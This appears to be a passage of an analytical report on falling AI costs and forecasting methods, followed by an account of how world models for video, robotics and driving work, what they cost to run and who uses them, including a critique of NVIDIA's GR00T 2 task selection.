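It is too early to score Altman's forecast for the end of 2027. The MIT group's rates imply a fall of 25- to 100-fold over two years, which would make the forecast optimistic. But GPT-5.2 came out only in December 2025, and Epoch AI's figures for newly reached scores imply a fall of several hundredfold in the first two years. A 100-fold fall in the price of matching GPT-5.2 on a standard test seems somewhat more likely than not. The odds are harder to judge for long pieces of work, where there is much less data.

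### Forecasts that prices would rise

David Rosenthal's blog post *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (August 2025) compared AI companies to drug dealers who give away the first dose. Rosenthal argued that prices were now rising and that customers needed bigger doses for the same effect. More commentators took this view in spring 2026. Futurism's *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* reported that Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, saw some signs that nearly free AI was ending but thought it too soon to be certain. In May, Daily Sabah's *After AI frenzy, companies begin to feel sting of soaring bills* reported that prices were rising across the board and quoted Kevin Simback, of the startup incubator Delphi Labs, on the end of "subsidized intelligence".

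Their timing was poor. Roytburg reports that the average price American businesses paid per token had already peaked in late February and was 41% lower by early September than in March.

As predicted, companies used more AI, and their bills rose steeply because agents use so many tokens. Many people who predicted higher prices were worried about these bills rather than the price per token. Daily Sabah attributed the rising costs largely to agents, and quoted a consultant who said a customer could pay 5 cents per million tokens instead of $15 by choosing a small model.

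Some prices did rise. Futurism reports that Anthropic stopped customers from running the agent tool OpenClaw on ordinary subscriptions and moved them to billing by the token. A heavy user who had paid a flat fee could then pay much more even if token prices stayed the same, and an index of token prices would not show the increase. Average token prices nearly doubled in China, and Phillips found that chip rents rose in 2026.

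Will Sommer, an analyst at Gartner, gave a financial reason to expect higher prices. According to Futurism, he told The Verge that AI companies would need revenue of close to $2 trillion a year by 2029 to pay for their data centres. Gartner calculated that token use would have to grow 50,000- to 100,000-fold by 2030 if companies made a 10% profit on each token. Providers therefore have a reason to charge more, but they may not be able to, because a competitor with spare chips can still gain by undercutting them.

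Two other forecasts that Gartner made in 2026 are not yet due. In January it predicted that using generative AI to resolve a customer's problem will cost more than $3 by 2030, more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, subsidies to end and customers' problems to become more complex. In June it predicted that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. Neither forecast gives a starting cost, so neither can be converted into a yearly rate of change.

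The $3 forecast looks doubtful if it mainly covers tokens. At the 68 cents per million that American businesses paid in early September 2026, $3 buys 4.4 million tokens, about 46 times what a typical agent job uses before answering. More of the $3 could easily go to skilled staff, whom Gartner also mentions, than to the model. The coding forecast is more plausible, because a developer can run many agents all day.

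### How AI compares with other technologies

Epoch AI compared its 13-fold rate with price records for four older technologies, and Pplware lists the yearly rates for those technologies. The table also gives logarithms and the time each would take to become ten times cheaper.

| Technology | Period | Times cheaper per year | Log points per year | Time to a tenfold fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
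| Household electricity, US | 1892–1973 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 47 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16 | 0.15 | 16 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51 | 0.41 | 5.6 years |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84 | 0.61 | 3.8 years |
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13 | 2.56 | 11 months |

Rates of decline have to be compared using logarithms because falls in cost compound. Dividing 13 by 1.05 would suggest that AI is getting cheaper about 12 times as fast as electricity did. In log points the ratio is more than 50, which matches the ratio of 47 years to 11 months. Roodman and Bye give the ratios as 54 for electricity, 18 for batteries, six for computing and four for DNA sequencing.

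The comparison favors AI in some ways. The detailed AI data cover three years early in the industry's life, while the electricity data are averaged over 81 years. Tom's Hardware points out that the computing data stop in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973. Epoch AI also tracks a changing set of services and always picks the cheapest, whereas the other records follow the market prices of more uniform products. Those market-price records can miss improvements in quality, such as a television that has a better picture than last year's but costs the same.

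These problems are still too small to explain why AI costs have fallen so much faster than those of other technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) lists cost trends for 66 technologies. In its data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by 0.84 log points a year, compared with 0.58 for hard disks and 0.50 for transistors. Even the low end of the MIT group's range for AI, a fivefold yearly fall, is 1.61 log points, nearly twice the rate for DNA sequencing.

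### How well do past trends predict costs?

Researchers can test a forecasting method on old data, a technique called hindcasting. They choose a past year, fit a trend only to data from before that year, extend the trend, and compare it with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this with six formulas for 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The two best-known formulas are the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed his law for aircraft in 1936.

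Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because production usually grows exponentially. If total production x grows as e^(gt) and cost is proportional to x^(−w), then cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of wg. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

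Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts of AI costs if growth in use slowed. Suppose total use grows tenfold a year while costs fall 13-fold, which makes Wright's exponent w about 1.1. If growth in total use then slowed to threefold a year, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall only 3.4-fold a year, while Moore's law would still predict 13-fold. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why cost forecasters should also watch demand.

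Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting formulas. Beer and sugar were among the easiest to predict. A more elaborate formula combining Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but gave such poor forecasts that the researchers dropped it.

Errors also grew quickly with time. The study's own forecast for electricity from household solar panels was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The high end of the range is four times the low end for 2020 and almost 28 times the low end for 2030.

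### A formula for forecast error

Farmer and Lafond worked out how fast such errors should grow. They describe cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of cost in period t, μ is the average change per period (negative if costs are falling), and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock is permanent, so if costs fall unusually far one year, the forecast for later years starts from the new, lower level and does not return to the old trend line.

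To forecast τ periods ahead, one measures the average change over the past m periods, multiplies it by τ and adds the result to the latest log cost. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks add up, which contributes τK² to the variance of the error. The measured average may also differ from the true μ. The variance of that estimate is K²/m, and because the forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, it contributes τ²K²/m. Together they give:

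variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Epoch AI has about three years of detailed data, or 12 quarterly changes. For a forecast two years ahead, m is 12 and τ is 8:

8 + 8²/12 = 8 + 5.3 = 13.3

The standard deviation of the error is √13.3 times K, or about 3.7K. Because a forecaster must also estimate K from the same few quarters, Farmer and Lafond multiply the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), here 11/9, which raises the standard deviation to about 4K.

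A five-year forecast from the same data has τ = 20, so the bracket becomes 20 + 33.3, or 53.3. The variance is four times that of the two-year forecast, and most of it comes from uncertainty about the true trend. More data would help the two-year forecast less. With 12 years of data instead of three, the two-year bracket would fall only from 13.3 to 9.3, because the variance from future shocks would remain.

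The table applies the two-year formula to AI, starting from a 13-fold yearly fall, which compounds to 169-fold over two years. It shows three values of K because the right value is uncertain. The second column gives the falls one standard deviation above and below the average quarterly fall of 47%.

| K per quarter | Ordinary quarterly falls | Typical error after two years | 95% range for the two-year fall |
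| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 41–52% | Factor of 1.5 | 76- to 380-fold |
| 0.3 | 28–61% | Factor of 3.4 | 15- to 1,900-fold |
| 0.5 | 13–68% | Factor of 7.5 | 3- to 9,400-fold |

The higher values of K seem more realistic because the cost of reaching a given score often stays flat for months and then drops suddenly. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have noisier costs. The two curves they fitted to that pattern give a K of about 0.5 and about 1 a quarter at AI's rate of improvement, though both are long extrapolations.

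Even so, a tenfold fall within two years looks likely. Under the model, the probability is about 99% if K is 0.3 and about 92% if K is 0.5. For a score that AI models reached two or more years ago, where costs fall only 4.7-fold a year, the probabilities drop to roughly 76% and 66%.

These figures probably understate the uncertainty somewhat. The simple formula underestimated the squared errors in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts by about half. Years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by more of the same, so they cancelled out less often than the model assumes. Costs also fell slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons of more than 11 years.

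The choice of technologies is also biased. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 but dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. That makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster at the start of a trend can't know whether a technology's costs will clearly fall.

### Solar panels, nuclear power and DNA sequencing

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar modules. A module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Extending that trend gives $0.27 in 2024, but wholesale prices had dropped to around $0.10 by then, so the central forecast was nearly three times the actual price. The model's 95% range for 2024, about $0.06 to $1.28, did include the actual price.

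The earlier solar forecast by Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009. Solar costs had risen in the years just before, partly because materials became more expensive. Industry experts correctly expected the rise to be short-lived. Higher chip rents in 2026 may be a similar interruption, and are weak evidence that the long-run fall in AI costs has ended.

Forecasts for nuclear power were wrong in the opposite direction. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, experts underestimated its cost in the United States by roughly a factor of three. Its measured cost rose by about 14% a year. Farmer and Lafond suggest that shared information, herding and vested interests can bias expert opinion. Vested interests are relevant to AI too, since OpenAI sells AI and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that use it.

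DNA sequencing is perhaps the best warning for anyone extrapolating a very steep trend. Its cost plunged from about 2008, levelled off for several years in the early 2010s, then fell again. Farmer and Lafond's 13 years of data give an average fall of 0.84 log points a year, while Epoch AI's longer record, to 2025, gives 0.61. Over ten years, those two rates lead to costs that differ by a factor of ten.

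*The real cost of sequencing* explains how such plateaus arise. Each new technique follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, and a long exponential trend is usually the sum of several of these curves. Costs level off when one technique matures before the next is ready. In AI, the switches to 4-bit numbers and to mixture-of-experts models both look like S-curves that are largely past their steep part. Costs could therefore stay flat for a year or two and then fall quickly again, and a forecaster who saw only the flat years might wrongly conclude that the decline had ended.

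## How do world models work, and what does it cost to run them?

A world model that generates interactive video needs roughly one data-centre chip per user in the simplest cases, and sixteen or more to simulate all of a self-driving car's sensors. At typical chip costs, an hour of simulated video costs between about $2 and $90. There are too few dated prices to tell how fast that cost is falling. Models that predict only what a robot needs, without generating video, can already run on a computer inside the robot.

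### Building a scene frame by frame

An interactive video generator produces each moment of a scene from the moments before it and the user's latest input. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes one such system. The user starts with a picture and a text description of the place, the characters and rules such as gravity. During the session, the user sends camera movements and short timed instructions, such as "the character moves forward". To make the next frame, the model starts from random noise and removes it over several passes, a process called denoising. The opening picture and text, the current inputs and a cache of recent frames guide this process. The model outputs 720p video with sound at 24 frames a second for as long as the session lasts.

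The cache holds a limited number of frames, and the oldest drop out as new ones arrive. This keeps the work per frame constant, but the model loses the information in the dropped frames. If a player turns away from a house for long enough, the model has to generate the house from scratch when the player turns back. Oasis, a Minecraft-like world from the startups Decart and Etched, sometimes put players somewhere else when they turned around, according to The Decoder's *Runway unveils first "General World Model" alongside major Gen-4.5 upgrades*. Runway says its own system also has imperfect long-term memory, and that textures and shapes degrade when the camera turns quickly.

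Errors also build up, because each frame becomes input for the next. In a toy calculation where each frame keeps 99.9% of the previous frame's accuracy, less than a quarter of the original accuracy is left after one minute at 24 frames a second (0.999^1440 ≈ 0.24). Real systems stay coherent for longer than they used to, but still only briefly. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which also runs at 24 frames a second, stays coherent for a few minutes, according to AWS's *World Models and the multimodal AI stack*.

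Robot developers need a generator that responds to motor commands, but few videos include them. To work without them, NVIDIA's DreamDojo learns from 44,000 hours of first-person video of people. The model infers "latent actions", compact codes for what changed between one frame and the next, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. A second round of training connects these codes to the motors of a particular robot. The real-time version runs at 10 frames a second and stays stable for over a minute, which is long enough to test many short tasks.

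According to NVIDIA, its larger Cosmos 3 model has a "reasoner" that interprets pictures, video and text, and a "generator" that then produces video and actions. The larger model has 64 billion parameters and the smaller one has 16 billion. The original generator makes a whole clip at once, so early frames can depend on later ones and nobody can intervene partway through. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced interactive versions in November, which work in short chunks that depend only on earlier chunks. According to *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026), part of their training used the model's own output as input so that the model learns to cope with its own mistakes.

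### Explicit 3D scenes

World Labs' Marble avoids the forgetting by generating the whole scene in advance. The user supplies text or pictures, and Marble returns a persistent 3D environment. Ordinary graphics software then draws the view from the user's position. A house behind the user stays in place because its shape is stored in a file.

The weakness is that a fixed scene doesn't react. A cup pushed off a table will hang in the air unless a developer adds a physics engine, so Marble's output alone can't predict the result of an action. AWS describes models of this kind as better at avoiding drift but more expensive. The main expense is generating the scene, which happens once, whereas a video generator has to generate new video for every visitor. If a scene cost $10 to generate (an invented figure) and 1,000 people visited it, each visit would cost one cent plus the small expense of drawing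 the view.

### Predicting less than a picture

V-JEPA 2, from Meta, doesn't generate frames. During training it sees videos with parts hidden and predicts a compressed description of the hidden parts, a list of numbers that can leave out details such as the texture of a tablecloth. To control a robot, it compares possible futures in this compressed form:

1. It converts the current camera view and a picture of the goal into descriptions, the second of which is z_goal.
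2. It considers many candidate sequences of movements.
3. For each sequence, it predicts the description z that the movements would lead to.
4. The robot carries out the first movement of the sequence with the smallest distance ‖z − z_goal‖, and the process starts again.

Meta trained the model on over a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of robot video. AWS reports that it picked up and placed objects successfully 80% of the time in laboratories that weren't in its training data. That is impressive for so little robot data, although these are among the easiest tasks in robotics. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 also predicts in compressed form. It learned entirely from recordings how to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes about 20,000 decisions in a row.

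Compressed predictions are harder for people to check than generated video. An engineer can see a cup pass through a table in a video, but the same mistake in a list of numbers may go unnoticed until the robot fails. A single picture of the goal is also a clumsy way to specify a long job, such as cleaning a kitchen.

### World action models and the GR00T 2 tests

Most general-purpose robot software starts with a model that can describe images in words and adds a module that outputs movements. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues that such a model can recognize a mug but hasn't learned what happens to it when a gripper closes on it. A world action model starts from a video model instead, so it has already learned how scenes change. It takes an instruction and the current camera view, predicts in compressed form how the scene will change,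 and derives motor commands from that prediction. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* notes that the model never has to produce full images. But because the commands come from the prediction, a wrong prediction leads directly to a wrong movement.

GR00T 2, which NVIDIA presented in November 2026, is the best-documented example. It receives recent camera frames, a text instruction and the robot's current state, and predicts future video and movements together. Small add-on modules translate the shared plan into commands for a particular arm, hand or humanoid, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). About 92% of its roughly 436,000 hours of training data is video of people at work, filmed with head-mounted cameras. The rest comes from handheld grippers and remotely operated robots.

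NVIDIA tested the model on 50 tasks. With no demonstrations on the robot, it succeeded in 40% of attempts on average. One demonstration per task raised the average to 71%, and five raised it to 95%. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time per task, and the extra training took about half an hour on a gaming graphics card.

NVIDIA's choice of tasks raised these results. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports TechRepublic's finding that NVIDIA picked the 50 from tasks on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations. This excluded tasks with low scores, so an average of 95% is much less surprising. As an invented example, if NVIDIA had started with 100 tasks and the 50 it left out averaged 50%, the average for all 100 would be 72.5%. The selection probably raised the scores for zero and one demonstration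 too, since tasks that are easy to learn from five demonstrations are likely to be easier than others to learn from fewer. The test shows how quickly the model learns tasks within its abilities, but not how many of the tasks a factory might want are within them.

*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's own announcement, leads with a different number: the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations. That is easy to achieve if the robot gets several tries. With ten tries per task, a robot that succeeds 15% of the time has an 80% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.85^10).

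The robots did well on longer jobs when a second AI model split the work into steps and monitored progress. They assembled a toy plane, a tractor and a car in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 without the second model. But this help is slow, and in a rubbish-sorting test the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions. GR00T 2 also has no sense of touch, and it sometimes misses small errors such as a half-turned screw. A humanoid that had to wipe up a spill with a towel under its foot succeeded less than half the time.

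### How well do the predictions match reality?

The published evidence on physical accuracy consists mostly of rankings. NVIDIA reports that Cosmos 3 leads several benchmarks, including Physics-IQ, which tests whether generated video obeys physical laws. First place shows only that competing models did worse, so it is little help in predicting whether a gripper that holds a cup in simulation will hold a real one. NVIDIA has criticised most simulated robot benchmarks because their training and test scenes usually share the same visual source, so a high score may only mean that the model memorised the setting. This criticism may also apply to GR00T 2's top-three rankings on four leaderboards.

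A more useful test is whether a robot does as well in the real world as it does inside a world model. NVIDIA made one such comparison while studying the value of human video, using 72 tasks on a robot called Dexter. As the share of human video in the training data rose from zero to 100%, the success rate rose from 64% to 77% in simulated video and from 50% to 70% on the real robot. The simulation correctly showed an improvement, but it overestimated the success rate by 14 points with no human video and by 7 points with only human video, so it understated the gain by 7 points. A developer could reasonably use a simulation like this to choose between two very different versions of a robot's software, but should not trust it to predict a failure rate.

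Real robot trials are also less precise than they look. Arkhangelskiy (2026) notes in *PhAIL* that researchers usually run 25 or fewer trials per condition and almost never report confidence intervals. If a robot succeeds in 20 of 25 trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 61% to 91%, which is too wide to distinguish a robot with an 80% success rate from one with a 70% rate. PhAIL, an open benchmark on a real robot arm, therefore records how long each success takes and compares the whole distribution of times.

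The same caution applies to GR00T 2's perfect scores. A humanoid running a smaller version of the model served popcorn in all 48 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, which would mean several failures a day at a busy popcorn stand.

### Why interactive video has a deadline

An interactive generator running at 24 frames a second must produce a frame every 42 milliseconds. It can't work ahead, because the next frame depends on input the user hasn't given yet. A language model can pause for half a second with little harm because the reader still has earlier words to read, and a generator of finished clips can take minutes.

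Generation speed therefore depends heavily on the number of denoising passes. The standard settings in *Cosmos 3* (2026), the technical report on the original models, use 50 passes. Doing these separately for each frame would leave 0.8 milliseconds per pass, far too little for a model with 16 billion parameters. The interactive versions need only four passes. Generating several frames together also helps, but it delays the response. If a chunk contains eight frames, the model has 333 milliseconds to generate it, and a new instruction may take that long to have any effect. Extra chips help only partly because the passes have to happen in order.

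This speed reduces quality. *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026) reports that Sim-Auto, the interactive model for self-driving cars, scores lower on image quality and simulated LiDAR (laser distance sensing) than the slower model it comes from. Its video quality and the agreement between its cameras are even below those of the previous generation. The report adds that developers still need to check separately whether these models are good enough for training and testing control software.

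### The cost of an hour

For a live session, the hardware cost is simple to write down:

cost per user-hour = chips needed × price per chip-hour / users sharing them

Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour, somewhat above the GB300's total hourly cost of $2.31, and serves one user at a time. Someone who played a world-model game for ten hours a week would use about $130 of computing a month, far more than most people pay for entertainment subscriptions. If half of the chips were idle between players at any given time, the cost would double.

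The table applies the $3 price to the speeds reported for the interactive Cosmos 3 models. The last column gives the cost of an hour of finished video at 30 frames a second, even if the model takes longer than an hour to produce it.

| Model and setting | Chips | Frames per second | Cost per hour of video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sim-Bimanual (two-armed robot, small picture) | 1 GB300 | 48.1 | $1.87 |
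| Sim-Auto, one camera | 1 GB200 | Meets its real-time target | At most $3 |
| Sim-Transfer (robot, with a physics engine) | 1 GB200 | 15.85 | $5.68 |
| Sim-Auto, seven cameras and LiDAR | 16 GB200s | 16.7 | $86 |

Moving from one camera to seven, plus LiDAR, multiplies the cost by nearly 30 or more. One likely reason is that the images from the different cameras have to be consistent with one another. If the model compares every part of each image with every part of all the others, that step alone takes 49 (7²) times as much computation. The cheapest row is for video that measures only 640 by 352 pixels. Runway's 720p video at 24 frames a second has about twice as many pixels per second as Sim-Bimanual's output at full speed.

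World action models have different costs because they can run on the robot. The smaller GR00T 2 takes 124 milliseconds per prediction on Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots, and each prediction covers a series of movements. A 4-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 controls a robot 15 times a second on the same computer. The owner buys the computer once and then pays for electricity instead of hourly fees, but other robots can't use the computer when its own robot is idle.

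### Is there a price trend?

No price series exists from which to estimate a trend. The AWS article gives undated costs for two systems: $468 per user-hour for OpenAI's video generator Sora and $50 per user-hour for a world model from the startup Odyssey. It puts a text model at 15 cents per hundred user-hours, which would make Sora about 312,000 times as expensive.

These numbers call for caution, partly because one of the article's two authors is an investor whose firm has backed a company in this field. The text figure is plausible as a provider's cost, because 0.15 cents would buy about 20,000 tokens at the 7 cents per million calculated earlier for a GB300, a reasonable amount for an hour of chat. Sora's $468, or 13 cents a second, looks more like a price charged to customers for finished clips. Odyssey's $50 is odd, because the article says each session needs one H100, and $50 is over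 20 times the hourly cost of a newer, faster chip. The figure either includes much more than hardware or is wrong. The article is also inconsistent about the trend. It says at one point that running costs have not improved and later that they are falling.

Decart claims that a custom-built engine has cut the cost of video 400-fold. A cut of that size would reduce $468 an hour to $1.17, close to the cheapest row of the table. This suggests that a very large one-off fall is possible if the original software is inefficient, but another 400-fold fall would require generating the same video on a tiny fraction of a chip.

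A proper price series would have to compare world models with the same resolution, frame rate, response time and length of time that a scene stays coherent, just as the series for language models compare models with the same test score. Developers have been changing all four at once. If a world model costs the same per hour as last year's but keeps a scene coherent for ten minutes instead of one, it is much better value, but a simple price per hour would not show the improvement.

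### Which savings carry over from language models?

AWS expects the cost of running world models to fall as it did for language models. Some of the same techniques should work, including better chips, smaller models and parameters stored with fewer bits. But at their recent rate of improvement, chips alone would take almost six years to cut the cost of a session from $3 to 30 cents.

Batching lets many users share each reading of the parameters, which saves a lot of time for text models but seems to help video models much less. A video model works on thousands of pieces of a picture in every pass, which keeps the chip busy even with one user. For Sim-Bimanual, 16 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 32 gigabytes, which a Blackwell chip can read in about 4 milliseconds, so four passes need about 16 milliseconds of reading. If a chunk contains eight frames, generating it takes 166 milliseconds,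 so sharing the readings would save at most about 10% of that time. With chunks of two frames, it would save at most 38%.

The cut from 50 denoising passes to four is probably the largest single saving so far, at about 12-fold, and has no close equivalent in ordinary language models. Further cuts can save at most another factor of four, because the minimum is one pass. Caching is already part of the design, and a shorter cache would save money only by shortening the model's memory.

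Another option is to relax the deadline. Runway describes a turn-based mode, where the video waits for the user to decide, and a mode where the user writes all the instructions in advance. A provider could then queue requests and keep its chips busy, much as it does with text. Runway finds that writing the instructions in advance also improves quality, because the text can describe what is about to come into view. Several people can also share one world. If four players watch the same picture, a $3 session costs each of them 75 cents, but they can't look in different directions.

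For robots, the largest saving comes from skipping image generation, as V-JEPA 2 and the world action models do. That doesn't help a developer who wants to test software that needs camera images as input.

### The same job in a hand-written simulator

A hand-written simulator is cheap to run but takes a lot of work to set up. Docca describes researchers training thousands of simulated robots in parallel with NVIDIA's Isaac Lab. Before that can happen, someone has to create the 3D objects and arrange the scene. According to NVIDIA, rebuilding one real place as a realistic simulated scene can take more than an hour. Alberto Taiuti, chief executive of Reactor, a startup that sells software for running world models more cheaply, told Inc. Russia that world models can avoid some of this work by generating scenes from a text description. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his point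 about labour is fair.

No published test compares the two costs for the same job, but a rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that setting up a scene takes an engineer one hour at $100, and that one $3 chip then runs 1,000 simulated robots in real time, so each robot-hour costs 0.3 cents. A world model needs no scene to be built but costs $3 per robot-hour. The two break even at

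$100 / ($3 − $0.003) ≈ 33 robot-hours per scene

With 1,000 robots running at once, the simulator passes that point after two minutes. The simulator is hundreds of times cheaper for training a robot by trial and error in one setting, which can take many thousands of robot-hours. But testing a robot for five minutes in each of 300 different kitchens would cost $75 with the world model and about $30,000 with the simulator, nearly all of it for setting up the scenes. The calculation leaves out the cost of adapting the world model to a particular robot and its cameras, which could easily exceed $75. Even so, world models look most competitive for jobs that need many different scenes and little time in each.

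Another argument is that world models have the advantage when scenes are complicated. The essay *World Models*, co-written by Pim De Witte of the world-model company General Intuition and separate from the survey of the same title, gives the example of a football stadium. A conventional program has to calculate what every fan does, and perhaps how each pair of fans interacts, so the work can grow with the square of the number of fans. A neural network does the same amount of work per frame whether the stadium is full or empty. That is true of the computation, but a fixed amount of computation also gives a fixed amount of detail. A network that draws 60,000 fans in one small picture isn't keeping track of each of them. Good simulators also avoid checking every pair, because a fan mostly affects people in neighbouring seats.

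For many robotics firms, accuracy may settle the choice between a physics engine and a video model before cost does. A physics engine calculates contact forces from equations that engineers can inspect, whereas a video model is trained only on how contact looks. O'Shei considers it far more reliable to calculate the positions of objects with a physics engine and use the neural network only to draw realistic camera images, as Sim-Transfer does. At $5.68 an hour plus the cost of the simulator, this combination costs more than either method alone in the examples above, and someone still has to build the scene. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) also presents the two as complementary, with the simulator providing precise physics and Cosmos adding rare events and visual variety.

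Hand-written simulators are also improving. Docca reports that the newest version of Isaac Lab, which uses a physics engine called Newton, trained robots up to 2.5 times as fast as the previous version in a test of delicate handling. It can also model cables and cloth, and the need to model them was long among the best reasons to learn physics from video.

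## Who uses world models today, and for what?

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the clearest example of a business that uses a world model to support a service the public already pays for. Robotics companies are mostly still running trials. Game makers, film-makers and designers can buy products marketed as world models, but the sellers disclose little about how many customers they have.

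Funding is the weakest evidence of adoption, because it shows only what investors expect. A release shows that a developer has a model to offer, and a trial shows that a potential customer thinks the model is worth some engineers' time. Paid use is stronger evidence, because the customer has weighed the model against other uses of the money. The strongest evidence is that an organisation uses the model every day in production and would suffer a real loss without it.

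The number of companies can fall quickly from one stage of adoption to the next. In an invented example, 100 robot makers download a model, 30 run a trial, five pay for it and one comes to depend on it. The model's developer could truthfully describe any of the 100 as a user in a press release.

### Driving

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated scenes for the company's driving software. Waymo built it on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and trained it further to produce LiDAR readings as well as camera images. The cars need both, so a simulator that produced only video could test just part of the software. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough for full autonomy.

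Engineers can change a simulated scene by giving a text instruction, rearranging the road and traffic, or driving the simulated car differently. Driving it differently lets them replay a real event with another decision, such as testing whether a Waymo car that gave way at a junction could safely have gone ahead. Methods that only reconstruct the original recording break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because the sensors never recorded the view from there. The world model makes the test possible by filling the gaps with plausible scenery. But if it has to invent what was behind a parked van, the test can't show what would have happened that day, only what might happen on a similar street.

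The model can also simulate events that are too rare to record. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Waymo says most simulation models in the industry are trained only on their developers' own road recordings, whereas Genie 3 had already been trained on a very large and varied collection of videos.

It is less clear how much Waymo relies on the model. The company calls simulation one of three pillars of its approach to safety, and Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the driving software trains on unusual scenarios in the generated worlds. Waymo also mentions a more rigorous safety benchmark, which implies that it uses the model for testing, but it does not say whether new software must pass those tests before release. This matters because Waymo could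 fairly easily give up a source of extra training examples, but a test that can block a release is part of the production process.

Waymo also reports that its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. Its world model probably generated only a small part of those miles. NVIDIA's Sim-Auto costs about $86 for an hour of simulated driving with seven cameras and LiDAR. At that price and an average of 30 miles an hour, a billion miles would cost almost $2.9 billion. Waymo's costs may be much lower, and it has a more efficient version of its world model for long scenes. Even so, it would make sense to keep full sensor simulation for difficult moments and test ordinary driving with something cheaper.

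Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, and they add about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is weak evidence that Waymo's world model makes the cars safer, because they had already driven nearly 200 million of those miles when Waymo announced the model, though it may have used the model privately before then.

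Waymo may depend more on the model as it expands. Bloomberg reports that the company expects the model to help it enter new markets, and El Español lists Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. The safety data come from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Atlanta, Austin and Phoenix, none of which has winters like Toronto's. Snow scenes generated by the model would let Waymo start preparing before its cars have spent a winter there, although people will still drive the first cars in a new city to map the streets.

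Waymo could build on a model from another Alphabet company, but other carmakers have to train their own simulator or adapt an open model such as Sim-Auto. Waymo's comment about the industry implies that some competitors have learned simulators, but not that they use them to decide when software is ready. TMTPost also counts occupancy networks as world models, but these do not by themselves predict what will happen next. The driving sector therefore has one well-documented user of world models, which is not enough to support a claim about most of the sector.

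### Robotics

NVIDIA's announcement of its world action model, GR00T 2, names four companies that are working with it. The last column gives the verb Docca uses for each company.

| Company | Task | NVIDIA's description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nexuni | Handling laundry | "Testing" |
| Siemens | Various industrial uses | "Evaluating" |
| Foxconn | Factory automation for making servers | "Applying" |
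| MicroAGI | Swapping Ethernet cables with a robot arm | "Using" |

The work at Nexuni and Siemens is still a trial. Foxconn's is harder to classify, because "applying" could mean laboratory tests or robots working on a production line. NVIDIA gives no figures for robots, hours worked or servers built. It also published the list on the day it introduced the model, so even partners with early access had little time to make it part of routine production. Foxconn's work is best counted as a trial until Foxconn or NVIDIA gives such a figure.

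NVIDIA's announcement also has a longer list of partners, including Bosch Research, Ambi Robotics and Skild AI. That list covers all the robotics technology in the announcement, including simulators and benchmarks, so some of the companies on it may not use world models.

MicroAGI starts with a world action model, GR00T 2, and improves it through trial and error in a hand-written simulator, Isaac Lab, where the physics engine Newton calculates the forces. The company's software agents build and calibrate the simulated environments. NVIDIA's research project GRAIL instead uses world models to help produce 3D objects and scenes that an ordinary simulator can load. A survey that asked robot makers to choose between "world model" and "simulator" would therefore give those that use both no accurate answer to choose.

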